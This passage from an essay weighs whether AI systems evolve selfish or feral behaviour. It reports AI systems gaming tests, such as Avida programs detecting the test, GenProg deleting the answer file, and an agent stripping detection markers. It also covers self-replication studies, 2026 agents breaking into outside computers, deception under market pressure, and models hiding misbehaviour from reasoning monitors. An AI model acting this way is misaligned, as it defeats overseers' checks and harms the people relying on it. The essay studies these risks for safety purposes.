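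This is a better reason than the one his critics answer, but it still doesn't justify the inference. Shepherds compete too, and a shepherd whose dog ignores commands loses sheep and money, so competition among shepherds favors obedient dogs. Competition limits how far a breeder can depart from what the market rewards, but predicting selfishness requires knowing what the market rewards, which competition doesn't determine. Boudry and Friederich cite aviation and nuclear power as industries that grew safer while firms competed. Hendrycks could cite poultry breeding as an example on the other side. No breeder wanted lame chickens, but breeders competing on price selected for rapid growth, and many birds ended up too heavy for their legs.

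Hendrycks's point about agents that become too entangled with a business to remove deserves more attention than Boudry and Friederich give it. By their own criterion, an agent would no longer be domesticated once the business depended on it too much to switch it off, even if it never left the company's systems.

### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

*Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, makes much the same distinction between breeder scenarios, which people control, and ecosystem scenarios, which nobody controls.

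Their examples of breeding include methods that developers already use. A program generates many versions of a prompt or a model, tests them, keeps the best and varies those again. Such genetic algorithms date from the 1960s and often beat human designers when a problem has too many possible solutions to check. Their main example of an ecosystem is Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. Ray wrote a program of 80 instructions that copied itself in a computer's memory, with occasional errors, and set no goal for it. Within hours, parasites of 45 instructions had evolved, which had lost the code for copying and used their neighbors' instead. Hosts that resisted the parasites evolved next.

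*Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021) explains the technical difference. In an evolutionary algorithm, a central program stops everything at the end of each generation, ranks the candidates and picks the parents. Self-replicating programs have no ranking and no shared generations. A program that meets the conditions for survival keeps running, and the longer it runs, the more copies it tends to make. Tierra was still a contained ecosystem that Ray had built and could switch off.

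Müller and colleagues think some current research is "edging closer" to an ecosystem. They point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system that keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, and has a language model rewrite it. If the new agent does well on tests, it joins the archive and may become a parent. The agents thus help to design their own successors. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that people chose the two sets of programming problems used as tests, so human standards largely determine which agents have offspring. He is right that this is breeding. But the system also shows that people can hand over the design of variants while keeping control of selection, which dog breeders could not do.

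The two sides disagree more sharply about whether breeding will stay under control. According to Müller and colleagues, farmers select animals for fur, milk or meat, which hardly affects the farmers' power over them. Developers, they say, select AI for cognitive ability, and people can control animals because human cognitive ability is superior. Boudry answers that programmers have selected chess computers for playing strength for decades, and that these computers now beat every grandmaster but are no harder to control than before.

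Chess computers show that skill doesn't bring a wish to escape. They are weaker evidence about control, because a chess program can only output moves. A coding agent that can read files, run commands and use the internet could do damage through a mistake or a badly chosen instruction, and a more capable agent could do more. This possibility is enough to support Müller and colleagues' claim that breeding AI is riskier than breeding cattle, but it does not establish that AI will seek power.

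They also object that nobody is in charge of the breeding. Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and pass it on, and many users, hobbyists and competitors then influence which versions spread. They think this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that this resembles most of agricultural history, when thousands of farmers bred their own crops and dogs without a central plan. He adds that breeders with different tastes select for different traits, which makes all AI less likely to converge on one selfish type.

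That is true of the average system, but when there are many breeders, the danger comes from the exceptions. One group that selects models for breaking into computers can cause trouble even if everyone else's models are harmless. Boudry admits that some people will select for addictiveness, evading filters or attack, but says that this harm, like the harm from cigarettes, comes from human intentions rather than blind evolution. This describes the cause fairly, but a regulator would need to act in either case.

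### The exchange of July 2026

In July 2026 the *Proceedings* published Boudry's letter "Domesticated, not feral", which condensed these arguments, and a reply to it. He and his opponents agree that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat, but disagree about how close it is and what to do in the meantime.

Müller and colleagues begin their reply with the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, an international statement on the environment. Under this principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. They conclude that when experts include the collapse of society among the possible outcomes, the only acceptable course is to act on the worst of those outcomes.

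In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that people who apply the precautionary principle consider the risks of a new technology but ignore the harm of doing without it. One of his examples is the suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, even though COVID-19 caused far more clots. But he mentions a narrower rule from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who criticizes the precautionary principle but would still allow special precautions against irreversible catastrophes.

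The Rio wording is milder than the conclusion that Müller and colleagues draw from it. "Cost-effective" requires someone to estimate the costs and benefits, and acting only on the worst case skips that estimate. The disagreement matters little for the one specific measure under discussion, a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, because Boudry also supports it. Such a ban would sacrifice little, since hardly any useful product needs to copy itself without permission. The principle would matter more for a proposal to stop all research on self-improving systems, which could sacrifice large benefits.

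The April paper compared AI to new diseases, asking whether it was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry answered that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in bats and other animals for a very long time, whereas AI has been domesticated for its entire history. In their reply, Müller and colleagues say he misread them. They agree about the virus's history, but say the similarity is that people knew every conceivable route to a new animal-borne disease before the pandemic and could have constrained those routes with stricter regulation. Boudry doubts that virologists knew every route, and notes that many expected influenza to cause the next pandemic. He says a ban on markets selling exotic animals would have lowered the risk but not removed it.

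Boudry is more accurate on the facts. "All conceivable routes" is too strong a claim about diseases, and it would be stronger still about software that nobody has written. But lowering a risk without eliminating it is a good reason to regulate, and roughly what "constrained" means. His original objection also remains sound, because a virus that jumps to humans is already adapted to spreading among hosts, while a chatbot that escapes from a laboratory would have no such history.

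In the most important part of their reply, Müller and colleagues argue that even people who control reproduction can go wrong, because they will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their "phenotype", meaning their outward behavior, and such tests can easily miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry largely concedes this but answers that breeders judged dogs by outward behavior for thousands of years without knowing any genetics.

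The size of the problem depends on how rare the failure is and how widely people use the system. A system that fails disastrously once in a million uses will pass a test of 3,000 uses 99.7% of the time. If people then use it ten million times a day, it will fail about ten times a day. Dog breeders could tolerate rare failures because one bad dog bites only a few people, whereas a bad model runs in thousands of places at once with the same defect in every copy.

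### What breeders get when they select

Boudry and Friederich never claim that domesticated means safe. People bred some pit bull terriers to fight, and the American Bully XL has sometimes attacked its own owners. Deliberate selection can also produce dangerous machines if a customer wants them. If an army selects drones for hitting targets, the drones are fully domesticated but still lethal. The army also has good reason to prefer drones that keep working when someone tries to jam or disable them, which would make it harder for the army itself to stop one.

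Breeders with harmless aims can also go wrong. In 1967 American breeders released the Lenape potato, which made excellent chips, but they had to withdraw it a few years later because it contained too much of a natural poison. They had tested only for the traits they wanted. Boudry and Friederich mention poisonous potatoes when they compare developers who don't understand their models with breeders who knew no genetics.

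Unconscious selection is probably a closer match for much of the AI industry than the breeding of foxes. A user who clicks on the nicer of two answers wants a nice answer and has no plan for the next model. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model flattered people excessively. The company had not intended this, and partly blamed a new training signal based on users' ratings. The withdrawal also supports Boudry and Friederich, because people selected against the trait once they noticed it.

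Selectors have more difficulty correcting a trait they can't detect. Boudry and Friederich discuss an AI agent that knows what its developers want and pretends to be docile. They reply that such an agent must already be selfish, so its deception can't explain how selfishness evolves. They add that a properly Darwinian explanation would require deception to build up gradually over many generations without prompting developers to select against it, and that nobody has given a compelling reason to expect this.

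Barnyard grass, a weed in Asian rice fields, came to look like young rice because farmers pulled out the plants they could recognize. The grass had no intentions, and the weeding supplied the selection pressure. Over centuries, the farmers' efforts to remove the weed improved its mimicry.

Something similar has happened in computers. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, collects dozens of stories from researchers. In one, Charles Ofria was working with Avida, a successor to Tierra, and wanted to prevent his self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutant appeared, his system tested it alone in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. This worked for a while, but then the population sped up anyway. The programs had evolved to respond to inputs that distinguished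 the test from their normal environment, and they did not copy themselves during the test. When Ofria made the test inputs resemble the normal ones, the programs evolved to use their speed-up only some of the time, at random, so some passed the test by luck and multiplied faster afterward.

The collection also describes GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software. Its tests compared a program's output with the correct output, which was stored in a file. One evolved program deleted the file and produced no output, so the tests found no difference. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* recounts a similar case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which an agent got a perfect score on a test for made-up reports of tool use by removing the markers the test used to detect them.

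These cases answer the charge of circularity, since none of the programs was selfish in any ordinary sense before it evolved to pass the test. They don't show that commercial AI will evolve the same way. Ofria's programs copied themselves by default and he only removed the ones he didn't want, over far more generations than any company's product line has had. He also noticed the problem, because he could measure how fast the programs copied themselves outside the test. Developers can detect it the same way if they monitor systems in use and don't rely on tests alone.

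A trait that tests miss matters more if it also leads companies to copy the AI agents that have it. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 agents cut corners only when nobody is checking. If this makes them no more useful, they pass the tests and stay at 1% of the population. If it makes them fast enough that companies copy them twice as often as the others, they make up about 56% after seven rounds of copying. Inspectors who caught and removed half of them in every round would cancel this advantage and hold them at 1%. An imperfect test is therefore still worth having if it can sometimes detect the trait.

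Better breeding techniques don't help if breeders select for the wrong thing. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* models a program's behavior as a single number, the probability that it takes one of two actions. The best value suddenly changes from 0.4 to 0.6, and initially only one program in 10,000 has the new value. In the simulations, natural selection alone took about 145 generations to remove 99% of the resulting loss in growth. This fell to 22 generations when programs also passed on what they had learned, and to about six when each program also made and tested one variant of itself per generation.

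If the evaluator wrongly treats 0.5 as the best value, the self-improving programs move quickly to 0.5 and stay there while their measured scores keep rising. Testing more variants only gets them there sooner. The lineage that had the right value from the start eventually outgrows them, because actual growth does not depend on the evaluator. By the paper's formula, the remaining loss shrinks by only about 4% per generation in the long run. If the evaluator's target is 0.55, the loss shrinks by about 1%, since a smaller mistake gives the correct lineage less of an advantage.

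In this model, selection by real results corrects the breeders' mistake, which is the reverse of what Hendrycks fears. This works because good behavior in the model is whatever makes a lineage grow. If addictive systems grow fastest in the real world, the same process will favor addictiveness. Neither breeding nor open competition is safe by itself, so in both cases someone has to check whether the systems that spread are the ones people would want.

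### What going feral requires

An animal population becomes feral when people lose control of its reproduction. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* sets a demanding version of this standard for computers. They would have to replicate themselves completely without human help, and continually get better at it, before they could evolve to succeed people. For AI systems this breaks down into four conditions:

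1. A system copies itself, including everything it needs to run, without a person's approval.
2. The copies differ, and their own copies inherit the differences.
3. The copies obtain computers and electricity, or money to pay for them.
4. They compete for these resources over many generations, and some variants do better than others.

The evidence is strongest for the first. Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported in March 2025 that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could replicate themselves, including some small enough to run on a personal computer. In some trials a system copied itself without explicit instructions. Müller and colleagues cite this work in their reply, along with a 2026 paper in which models exploited weaknesses in other computers to make unauthorized copies of themselves. They say this ability is not yet a result of evolution, but that it makes an ecosystem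 possible.

Researchers usually run such trials on machines they have prepared. In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests that breaks replication into parts. The best model at the time could often rent computing power and write programs that spread themselves, but it struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. Models have improved a great deal since, so these failures are a poor guide to what current systems can do. The breakdown is still useful because it separates copying a file, which is easy, from keeping the copy running, which takes money and hardware.

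For now, the AI systems that could most easily multiply unnoticed are not the most dangerous ones. A small model can run on an ordinary computer without the owner's permission, but it is less capable of evading people. The most capable models need expensive servers, whose owners are likely to notice unauthorized use.

Heritable variation has received much less attention. A system that makes exact copies of its weights could spread but not evolve, like most computer viruses. An AI agent could vary its copies by editing their instructions or training them further. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes a faster route that the April paper suggests. A language model would work out what it needs to survive, find suitable code and add it, whereas bacteria borrow genes but cannot search for the ones they need.

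The incidents of 2026 bear mostly on the third condition. During tests of their hacking skills, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organizations' computers, and in the largest case hundreds of agents worked together. An agent that can enter a stranger's computer might also run a copy of itself there, so these events make it harder to rely on sealed test environments. The incidents are weak evidence of Darwinian evolution, however. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the largest case and reported in August 2026 that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test's scorer worked. Developers who reward high scores can produce that behavior without any history of blind selection. OpenAI also moved to contain its agents and later paused some training, which a company can do only while it still controls which of its models continue.

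The incidents therefore weaken the claim that domestication keeps AI safe more than the claim that AI is domesticated. Boudry can still say that people control AI's reproduction, but developers who cannot contain their systems have less reason to be confident that this control will last.

Rana and Singh suggest adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to the checks that companies already make. It would cover the system of tools and agents around a model as well as the model's own abilities. Measures based on the four conditions could include how many copies agents have started without approval, how much those copies differ, and whether anyone can list and stop them all. Low numbers would support Boudry's view that a dangerous regime is still some way off, while rising numbers would support his opponents.

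Boudry and Friederich also doubt that escape would lead to blind evolution. They argue that intelligent systems might plan their own successors, and they ask why a superintelligent AI would submit to such a clumsy process. One system that controlled all the others could perhaps avoid it. Foresight would not be enough among many independent systems, because each would plan only its own descendants. Human groups that plan larger families, for example, still become a larger share of the population.

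If AI did go feral, attempts to remove it could make it hardier. Müller and colleagues compare this to antibiotics, which kill susceptible bacteria and leave the resistant ones. Suppose there are a million feral copies, 100 of them hard to find, and each sweep removes 99% of the ordinary copies and half of the hard-to-find ones. If nothing multiplies between sweeps, about 14 copies remain after three sweeps, nearly all of them hard to find. Whether the sweeps succeed depends on how fast the hard-to-find copies multiply. If they double after each sweep, their number returns to 100, and if they triple, it grows by half each time.

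Boudry accepts that feral AI would be hard to eradicate and thinks that some will probably appear one day. He expects an arms race in which well-behaved AI systems would help hunt down feral ones, much like the race between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

The record of computer viruses is somewhat reassuring, though most of them could not evolve and none could write its own improvements. The point about parasites is weaker. Parasites often spare their hosts because a parasite that killed them all would die out too. But the chytrid fungus infects hundreds of amphibian species and has probably wiped out about 90 of them, because it can survive the loss of any one species by living on others. Feral AI would have a similar reason to leave people alive while it needed them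 to run power stations and make chips, but it would lose that reason if machines could do the work.

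## Whether selection makes AI systems selfish

A feral AI system that copied itself without harming people would be a much smaller threat than the one Hendrycks describes. He expects harm because he holds, in line 5 of his argument, that natural selection tends to favor selfish behavior. Writers in this debate use "selfish" in at least three ways, and some of their disagreements disappear once it is clear which meaning each writer intends.

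### Three meanings of "selfish"

Selfish replication, in Dawkins's sense of "selfish", only requires that something promote its own copying. A gene that makes a robin feed its chicks qualifies because the chicks probably carry copies of it, although feeding chicks is hardly selfish behavior. A prompt that people share because it makes chatbots more honest would qualify too.

Selfish behavior is behavior that helps whatever exhibits it to spread at the expense of others, and Hendrycks (2024) uses the word in the same sense in his course slides. For example, soon after hatching, while still blind, a cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest, and the host birds then feed it alone.

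A selfish motive is a concern for one's own benefit above other people's. Someone can have a selfish motive without acting selfishly, as when a greedy shopkeeper treats every customer fairly because cheats lose business.

Lines 1 to 4 of Hendrycks's argument require at most selfish replication, but line 5 requires selfish conduct that harms people. In his slides, Hendrycks supports line 5 by arguing that a population of altruists is unstable because a selfish newcomer can exploit them all. But this concerns agents that compete with one another. Flowers compete for bees by offering nectar, so a flower can outcompete other flowers while feeding the bees. Likewise, an AI system that wins customers by doing better work displaces its rivals and leaves the customers better off. Hendrycks therefore can't infer harm to people from rivalry among AI systems without his extra premises about harmful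 traits and competition with people.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a stronger claim about open ecosystems, where selfish replication "reliably gives rise to cheating, parasitism, deception, and manipulation", according to the Living Library's copy of their abstract. The parasites in Tierra are a fair example, since they had no motives and still exploited their neighbors' code. They could exploit only other programs, but an escaped AI system could also exploit people's computers and bank accounts. The claim is therefore more worrying for escaped systems than for commercial ones. For commercial systems, the result depends on what people select for, as Boudry repeats in Quillette.

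Line 6 doesn't require AI systems to be selfish, because competition can lead managers to weaken safety measures whatever their systems are like. Line 7 requires only selfish behavior if the worry is that influential systems will do harm. Slot machines behave selfishly in this sense, because casinos keep the ones that take the most money from players, even though the machines have no reasons or motives. But Hendrycks sometimes seems to mean more than selfish behavior. In their overview of catastrophic risks, Hendrycks and colleagues write that AI systems would have "no more reason to cooperate with us than we do with gorillas". If the danger is that AI systems will weigh up whether people are worth keeping, the systems need something like motives, and meeting a behavioral definition of selfishness doesn't show that they have any.

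*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* uses "selfish" to describe a motive. It describes an organism as caring only about its own survival and that of its offspring, and concludes that nobody should worry about AI wanting to enslave or exterminate humanity. Hendrycks's argument is about conduct, so he could accept that AI wants nothing and still keep his argument. The paper's main worry also fits his definition of selfishness. It cites cases in which chatbots agreed with people's delusions and the people became psychotic or killed themselves. If agreeing with everything keeps users talking, and companies copy the chatbots that keep users talking, the behavior spreads at the users' expense. The paper calls such systems the opposite of selfish because they please their users, but what pleases users doesn't always benefit them.

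### Whether a deployed model has anything at stake

Boudry denies that current language models have any interests. He doesn't think interests require consciousness. A moth with deceptive markings on its wings doesn't know what they do, but moths whose markings fool predators leave more young, so the genes for those markings have a stake in whether the deception works. He calls whatever has such a stake a "locus of interest". A deployed model that misleads a user gains no extra copies by doing so. Boudry therefore thinks it only appears to deceive, much as a chatbot that declares its undying love only appears to love.

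He draws on an essay by Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology. Drexler argues that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures", and that whole systems don't face pressure to survive. A single AI product may also consist of dozens of models that start up for one task and then stop, so it may contain no lasting entity that could benefit from anything.

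Both points hold for one conversation with one copy of a model, but a product line is different. When OpenAI used people's ratings as a training signal for GPT-4o, the answers people liked shaped the weights used in every later conversation. The copies that served customers left no descendants, but selection can still shape their behavior, just as skin cells leave no descendants yet behave in ways that helped earlier animals reproduce. So Boudry goes too far when he writes that nothing about a deployed model's propagation depends on how well it deceives. If users rate a misleading answer highly and the developer trains on that rating, the model's propagation depends partly on deception.

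Drexler's point still limits what this feedback can produce. Ratings may favor flattery, but they don't obviously favor resistance to being switched off. Selection would favor resistance only if somebody or something kept the resistant systems more often than the others. The payroll agents that managers hesitate to remove may be an example, although they spread because of their position in the business and would spread even if they never resisted anyone.

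Müller and colleagues reply to Boudry that deception already emerges from training and that AI systems may soon use it to "create leverage over humans". Boudry answers that evolved creatures have drives that persist in every situation, including a deep impulse to stay alive, while a program's goals are narrow and apply only to its task. He quotes the AI scholar Jerry Kaplan, who expects that even a superintelligent system would sit and wait for input. This describes a chatbot well but is less reassuring about agents, because a developer can keep one running for days by having a program prompt it again whenever it stops.

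The more important reply is that a system can cause harm without benefiting from it, as faulty brakes do. One reader of Boudry's post pointed to the largest of the 2026 break-ins, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had no offspring to benefit, and the reader argued that competence at pursuing a task was enough to cause the harm. Boudry concedes that the appearance of deception "can be worrying enough" when AI systems can imitate deceptive people.

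His argument matters more for predicting the kind of harm. An agent with a lasting aim will try another approach when one fails, and its copies will all push toward the same aim. If an agent has only a bad habit, it will repeat the habit wherever something triggers it, and people can learn to avoid the trigger. Boudry and the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of advanced AI, disagree about which description fits. The group defends talk of AI "drives" as useful for predicting behavior. Boudry objects that a scenario with many AI systems can still wrongly assume that each has a coherent set of drives. Tests could help resolve this, for example by checking whether copies of a model pursue the same unrequested aim in many unrelated tasks. But a system that shows no such aim could still do great damage on a single task someone gives it.

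### Harm as a by-product

One can believe that evolution makes AI dangerous but that selfishness is not the reason. The philosophers Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao take this position in the title of their paper "Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous" (*Philosophy of Science*, 2026). It could be true if, for example, selection for a harmless trait also made a harmful one more common.

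Biologists call this correlated selection. People with long arms tend to have long legs, partly because some of the same genes affect both. If long arms led to more children and leg length made no difference, legs would still get longer over the generations. In "The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters" (1983), the biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold showed how to separate a trait that selection favors from one that merely accompanies it. Their formula is

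Δz̄ = Gβ

Here Δz̄ is the list of changes in the average traits over one generation. G is a table of how much each trait varies heritably and how far the traits vary together. β, the selection gradient, records how much relative fitness changes when one trait increases by one unit and the others stay the same. For two traits, the formula becomes

Δz̄₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

Δz̄₂ = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂

Let trait 1 be the number of tokens an AI agent uses, tokens being the short pieces of text that language models read and write, and let trait 2 be its accuracy. Measure both so that their variance is 1, and suppose their covariance is 0.8, because agents that write out their working get more answers right. Companies prefer agents that use fewer tokens, so β₁ is −0.5. They never check the answers, so β₂ is 0. Then

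Δz̄₁ = 1 × (−0.5) + 0.8 × 0 = −0.5

Δz̄₂ = 0.8 × (−0.5) + 1 × 0 = −0.4

Accuracy falls almost as much as token use, although nobody prefers wrong answers. If inheritance is exact, the selection term of the Price equation for accuracy is also −0.4, so someone who looked only at that term might conclude that customers were punishing accuracy. Lande and Arnold estimated β by multiple regression, which compares agents that differ in one trait while holding the others constant, but it can't control for unmeasured traits.

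According to the formula, accuracy stays level if companies reward it with a β₂ of 0.4, but token use then falls by only 0.18, so most of the saving is lost. A better solution is to change G. If the agents did arithmetic with a calculator, they could be brief and accurate, the covariance would shrink toward zero, and selection for brevity would do little damage to accuracy. Animal breeders can rarely alter G so directly, but AI developers do it whenever they add a tool or change a training method. A G estimated from this year's agents may therefore be useless for next year's.

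Correlated selection can also improve a trait. If the covariance were −0.8, the same pressure to save tokens would raise accuracy by 0.4. Correlated selection is therefore a reason to find out which traits go together before rewarding one of them, but it doesn't justify general pessimism about AI.

### A market in arithmetic

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) produced this effect with real language models in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Each of their populations had 20 agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a task. Claude had written the starting prompts as variations on one plain instruction to answer arithmetic questions.

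Every agent began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, they paid nothing for errors but 1 unit for each token of output. Agents whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt, and the researchers replaced them with new agents. Claude wrote each new agent's prompt by rewriting that of one of the five most profitable survivors. In a neutral condition without money, the researchers removed two random agents every round and replaced them by rewriting the prompts of randomly chosen agents. The table gives averages over ten runs of each condition.

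| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lines left, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
| Tokens charged | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

When tokens cost money, nine out of ten answers ended up wrong. The surviving prompts contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while prompts in the other market included instructions to double-check calculations. Claude is much worse at multiplying five-digit numbers when it doesn't write out the steps, so the prompts that saved tokens also made the answers less accurate. Token use and accuracy had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and 0.78 in the neutral condition, so the correlation came from the model and not from the markets.

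The populations changed quickly. An agent that used 309 tokens a round lost 209 units each time and went bankrupt in the fifth round. Each run of the token market replaced about 50 agents, and in eight of the ten runs every agent at the end descended from one founder. The agents were still using more tokens on average than their pay covered, so accuracy might have fallen further in a longer run. In the market that fined errors, an agent had to get at least 80% of its answers right to avoid losing money over time. About 19 replacements per run were enough to bring average accuracy to 94%.

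Part of the improvement in the market that fined errors may have come from the rewriting of prompts rather than from selection. In the neutral condition, which had no selection, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, perhaps because Claude tends to make prompts more careful and detailed when it rewrites them. With only ten runs, this rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.117 after correction for multiple tests), but Pilgrim and colleagues say they cannot rule out such a bias. It would belong to the transmission term of the Price equation. The market that fined errors still ended significantly above the neutral condition in accuracy, though not in token use. The collapse in the token market is stronger evidence of selection, because accuracy fell by 27 points while any bias in the rewriting was probably pushing it up.

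The agents had no information about how the market paid, no feedback and no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not have schemed. The model that rewrote the prompts had no information about the incentives either. Pilgrim and colleagues say the result resembles selfish behavior as Hendrycks describes it, without any agent pursuing its own interest. The comparison is fair if one means selfish conduct, since the prompts that saved tokens were copied and whoever needed the answers was worse off. But wrong answers did not help a prompt spread. They were a side effect of saving tokens, whereas a cuckoo gets more food because the other eggs are gone. A regulator would have to treat the two cases differently. Checking more answers would probably have solved the problem in this market, but an agent that profits from deceiving its customers might learn from such checks to deceive the checkers too.

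The researchers acknowledge that the experiment bears little resemblance to a real economy. They used one model and one kind of task, and after a pilot they adjusted the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds. The agents never traded or communicated, so the design is close to an ordinary evolutionary algorithm. One market fined errors and the other charged for tokens, so the two differed in two ways at once, and no market did both. The lack of a market that did both matters most for the argument about AI, because customers who buy arithmetic usually notice if it is wrong 90% of the time. Pilgrim and colleagues answer that in some fields people cannot check the work, or don't bother. If a tax adviser's AI agent skipped the hard parts, nobody might notice for years, and a market that charges for tokens would then favor it.

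### Other experiments on competing agents

In "Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents" (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes tested whether populations of AI agents become stingier or more generous. Their agents played a donor game, in which one agent can give some of its resources to another, which receives twice that amount. The donor is left with less, but if everyone gives, everyone gains. After each of ten generations, the best-scoring half survived, and new agents wrote their own strategies after receiving the survivors' advice.

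Giving increased among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not increase reliably with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and decreased with GPT-4o. If selection favored selfish conduct by default, giving should have declined in all three. When agents could also spend resources to punish others, the Claude populations scored even higher, while the other two did not benefit. Agents could learn how a partner had behaved earlier, so generous agents could get more help from others.

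This experiment involves selection in a population, because scores determined which agents remained. But the agents knew the rules and designed new strategies with them in mind, so it also involves guided variation. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that their design can't rule out a bias in how new agents wrote their strategies. The neutral condition in the arithmetic market suggests that such a bias is a real possibility, since prompts there may have improved without any selection. Even so, the results pose a problem for Line 5. Agents playing the same game under the same survival rule developed opposite behavior depending on the underlying model, so developers have a good deal of influence over the outcome.

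Batu El and James Zou studied competition without a population of agents in "Moloch's Bargain" (2025). They trained language models to win over simulated audiences of customers, voters and social media users. In their main results, sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. In elections, vote share rose by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. The models made more false claims even when instructed to stick to the facts.

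Training on audience approval favored some messages over others, but no agents died out or left descendants. None did in the bidding arena of "Evolving Deception" (2026), by Zonghao Ying and colleagues, either, despite the title. The agents bid for contracts, reflected on how they had done, and rewrote their own instructions. They came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. A single persistent agent could learn to do this without any rival being replaced.

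These two experiments are better evidence for the danger that Hendrycks describes than for his explanation of it. In both, deception helped an agent win at the expense of the people or agents it misled, as selfish conduct requires. But learning produced the deception, so the same problem could arise with only a handful of AI systems and no turnover among them. The arithmetic market is better evidence for population selection, although the harm there was a by-product.

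Testing Line 5 directly would require a combined experiment with a population of agents that could gain by misleading customers, a neutral condition, and customers who sometimes found out and left. Varying how often customers found out would show how much checking is needed for honest agents to do better than misleading ones.

### When selection favors helping people

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), by Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of the MIT Sloan School of Management, models a harder case in which helping people slows an AI system's own growth. An "aligned" copy uses part of its resources to serve people, while a "self-directed" copy uses all of them to replicate. Copies in each lineage inherit a probability of acting in the aligned way. The systems don't think about human welfare, and Lo and Zhao ask only which probability leads to the fastest growth over many generations.

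Lo and Zhao argue that selection can favor AI lineages that help people, because some failures affect a whole lineage together. Copies of a model share weights and infrastructure, so one flaw or one outage can stop them all. If people then restore the copies that have helped them, helping works as a kind of insurance. Without such failures, one might expect selection to favor no help at all, since a lineage that helps people bears the whole burden while all AI lineages share the benefit of a healthier or richer human population.

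Suppose, to use invented numbers, that in an ordinary round a self-directed copy leaves three copies and an aligned one leaves one. In every fifth round a failure stops the whole lineage, and people restore all the aligned copies and none of the others. A purely self-directed lineage grows to 81 times its original size in four rounds and is wiped out in the fifth. A purely aligned lineage survives but never grows. If each copy has a 30% chance of being aligned, the lineage multiplies by 2.4 in each ordinary round and by 0.3 after the failure. It is then almost ten times its original size after five rounds, and no other probability produces more growth.

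If copies failed independently of one another, the insurance would be worthless. A self-directed copy would leave 2.4 copies on average and an aligned one only 1, so the self-directed lineage would come to outnumber the aligned one.

The insurance also depends on how accurately people decide whom to restore. If they fail to restore 10% of the aligned copies and restore 10% of the self-directed ones, the best probability falls from 30% to 20%. It is zero at error rates above about 21%. Independence has a similar effect. Even if people make no mistakes, helping them is no longer an advantage once copies recovering without them add an average of 0.375 copies for each copy that the failure hit. Lo and Zhao prove that their own model has both kinds of threshold.

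Selection may erode both conditions. A lineage can develop its own means of recovery and stop needing help. As the AI population grows, each system may also get too little of the limited human help for it to matter much. Checking which systems deserve restoration takes effort, and people who leave it to others still get most of the benefits. In the model, natural selection therefore favors people who don't check, unless checking brings them some private benefit and enough others already do it. But natural selection among people takes generations, and governments can act faster. A law that made companies pay for the checking would remove much of the temptation to leave it to others.

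Selection may favor some helpful behavior, but too little for humans to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity helps the human population grow, that self-directed activity harms it, and that both effects increase as AI becomes more abundant. A system that is helpful a tenth of the time could satisfy the conditions for alignment and still contribute to human decline. People would then be less able to restore AI systems, which would weaken the reward for helping people. If AI can't recover without human help, this decline also shrinks the AI population and its harmful influence, and under the model's assumptions AI can't drive human numbers to zero. Humans lose this protection if AI can recover on its own.

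Punishing self-directed systems works only within limits. A weak penalty doesn't discourage them, but a very strong one can make looking aligned or evading control a better strategy than changing. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues, who penalized AI systems for misbehavior that showed up in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the systems kept misbehaving but stopped writing about it. Better evaluation therefore helps more in this model than harsher punishment.

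The model assumes that helping puts the helper at a disadvantage, which makes its predictions too pessimistic for the present market, where companies mostly copy AI systems because the systems do useful work. The assumption fits better if AI systems come to control their own computing power and can use it to copy themselves. The model therefore gives developers a reason to keep people involved in restoring failed systems, and to prevent AI agents from recovering without permission, while developers can still choose how to build them.

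## Levels of selection and new kinds of individual

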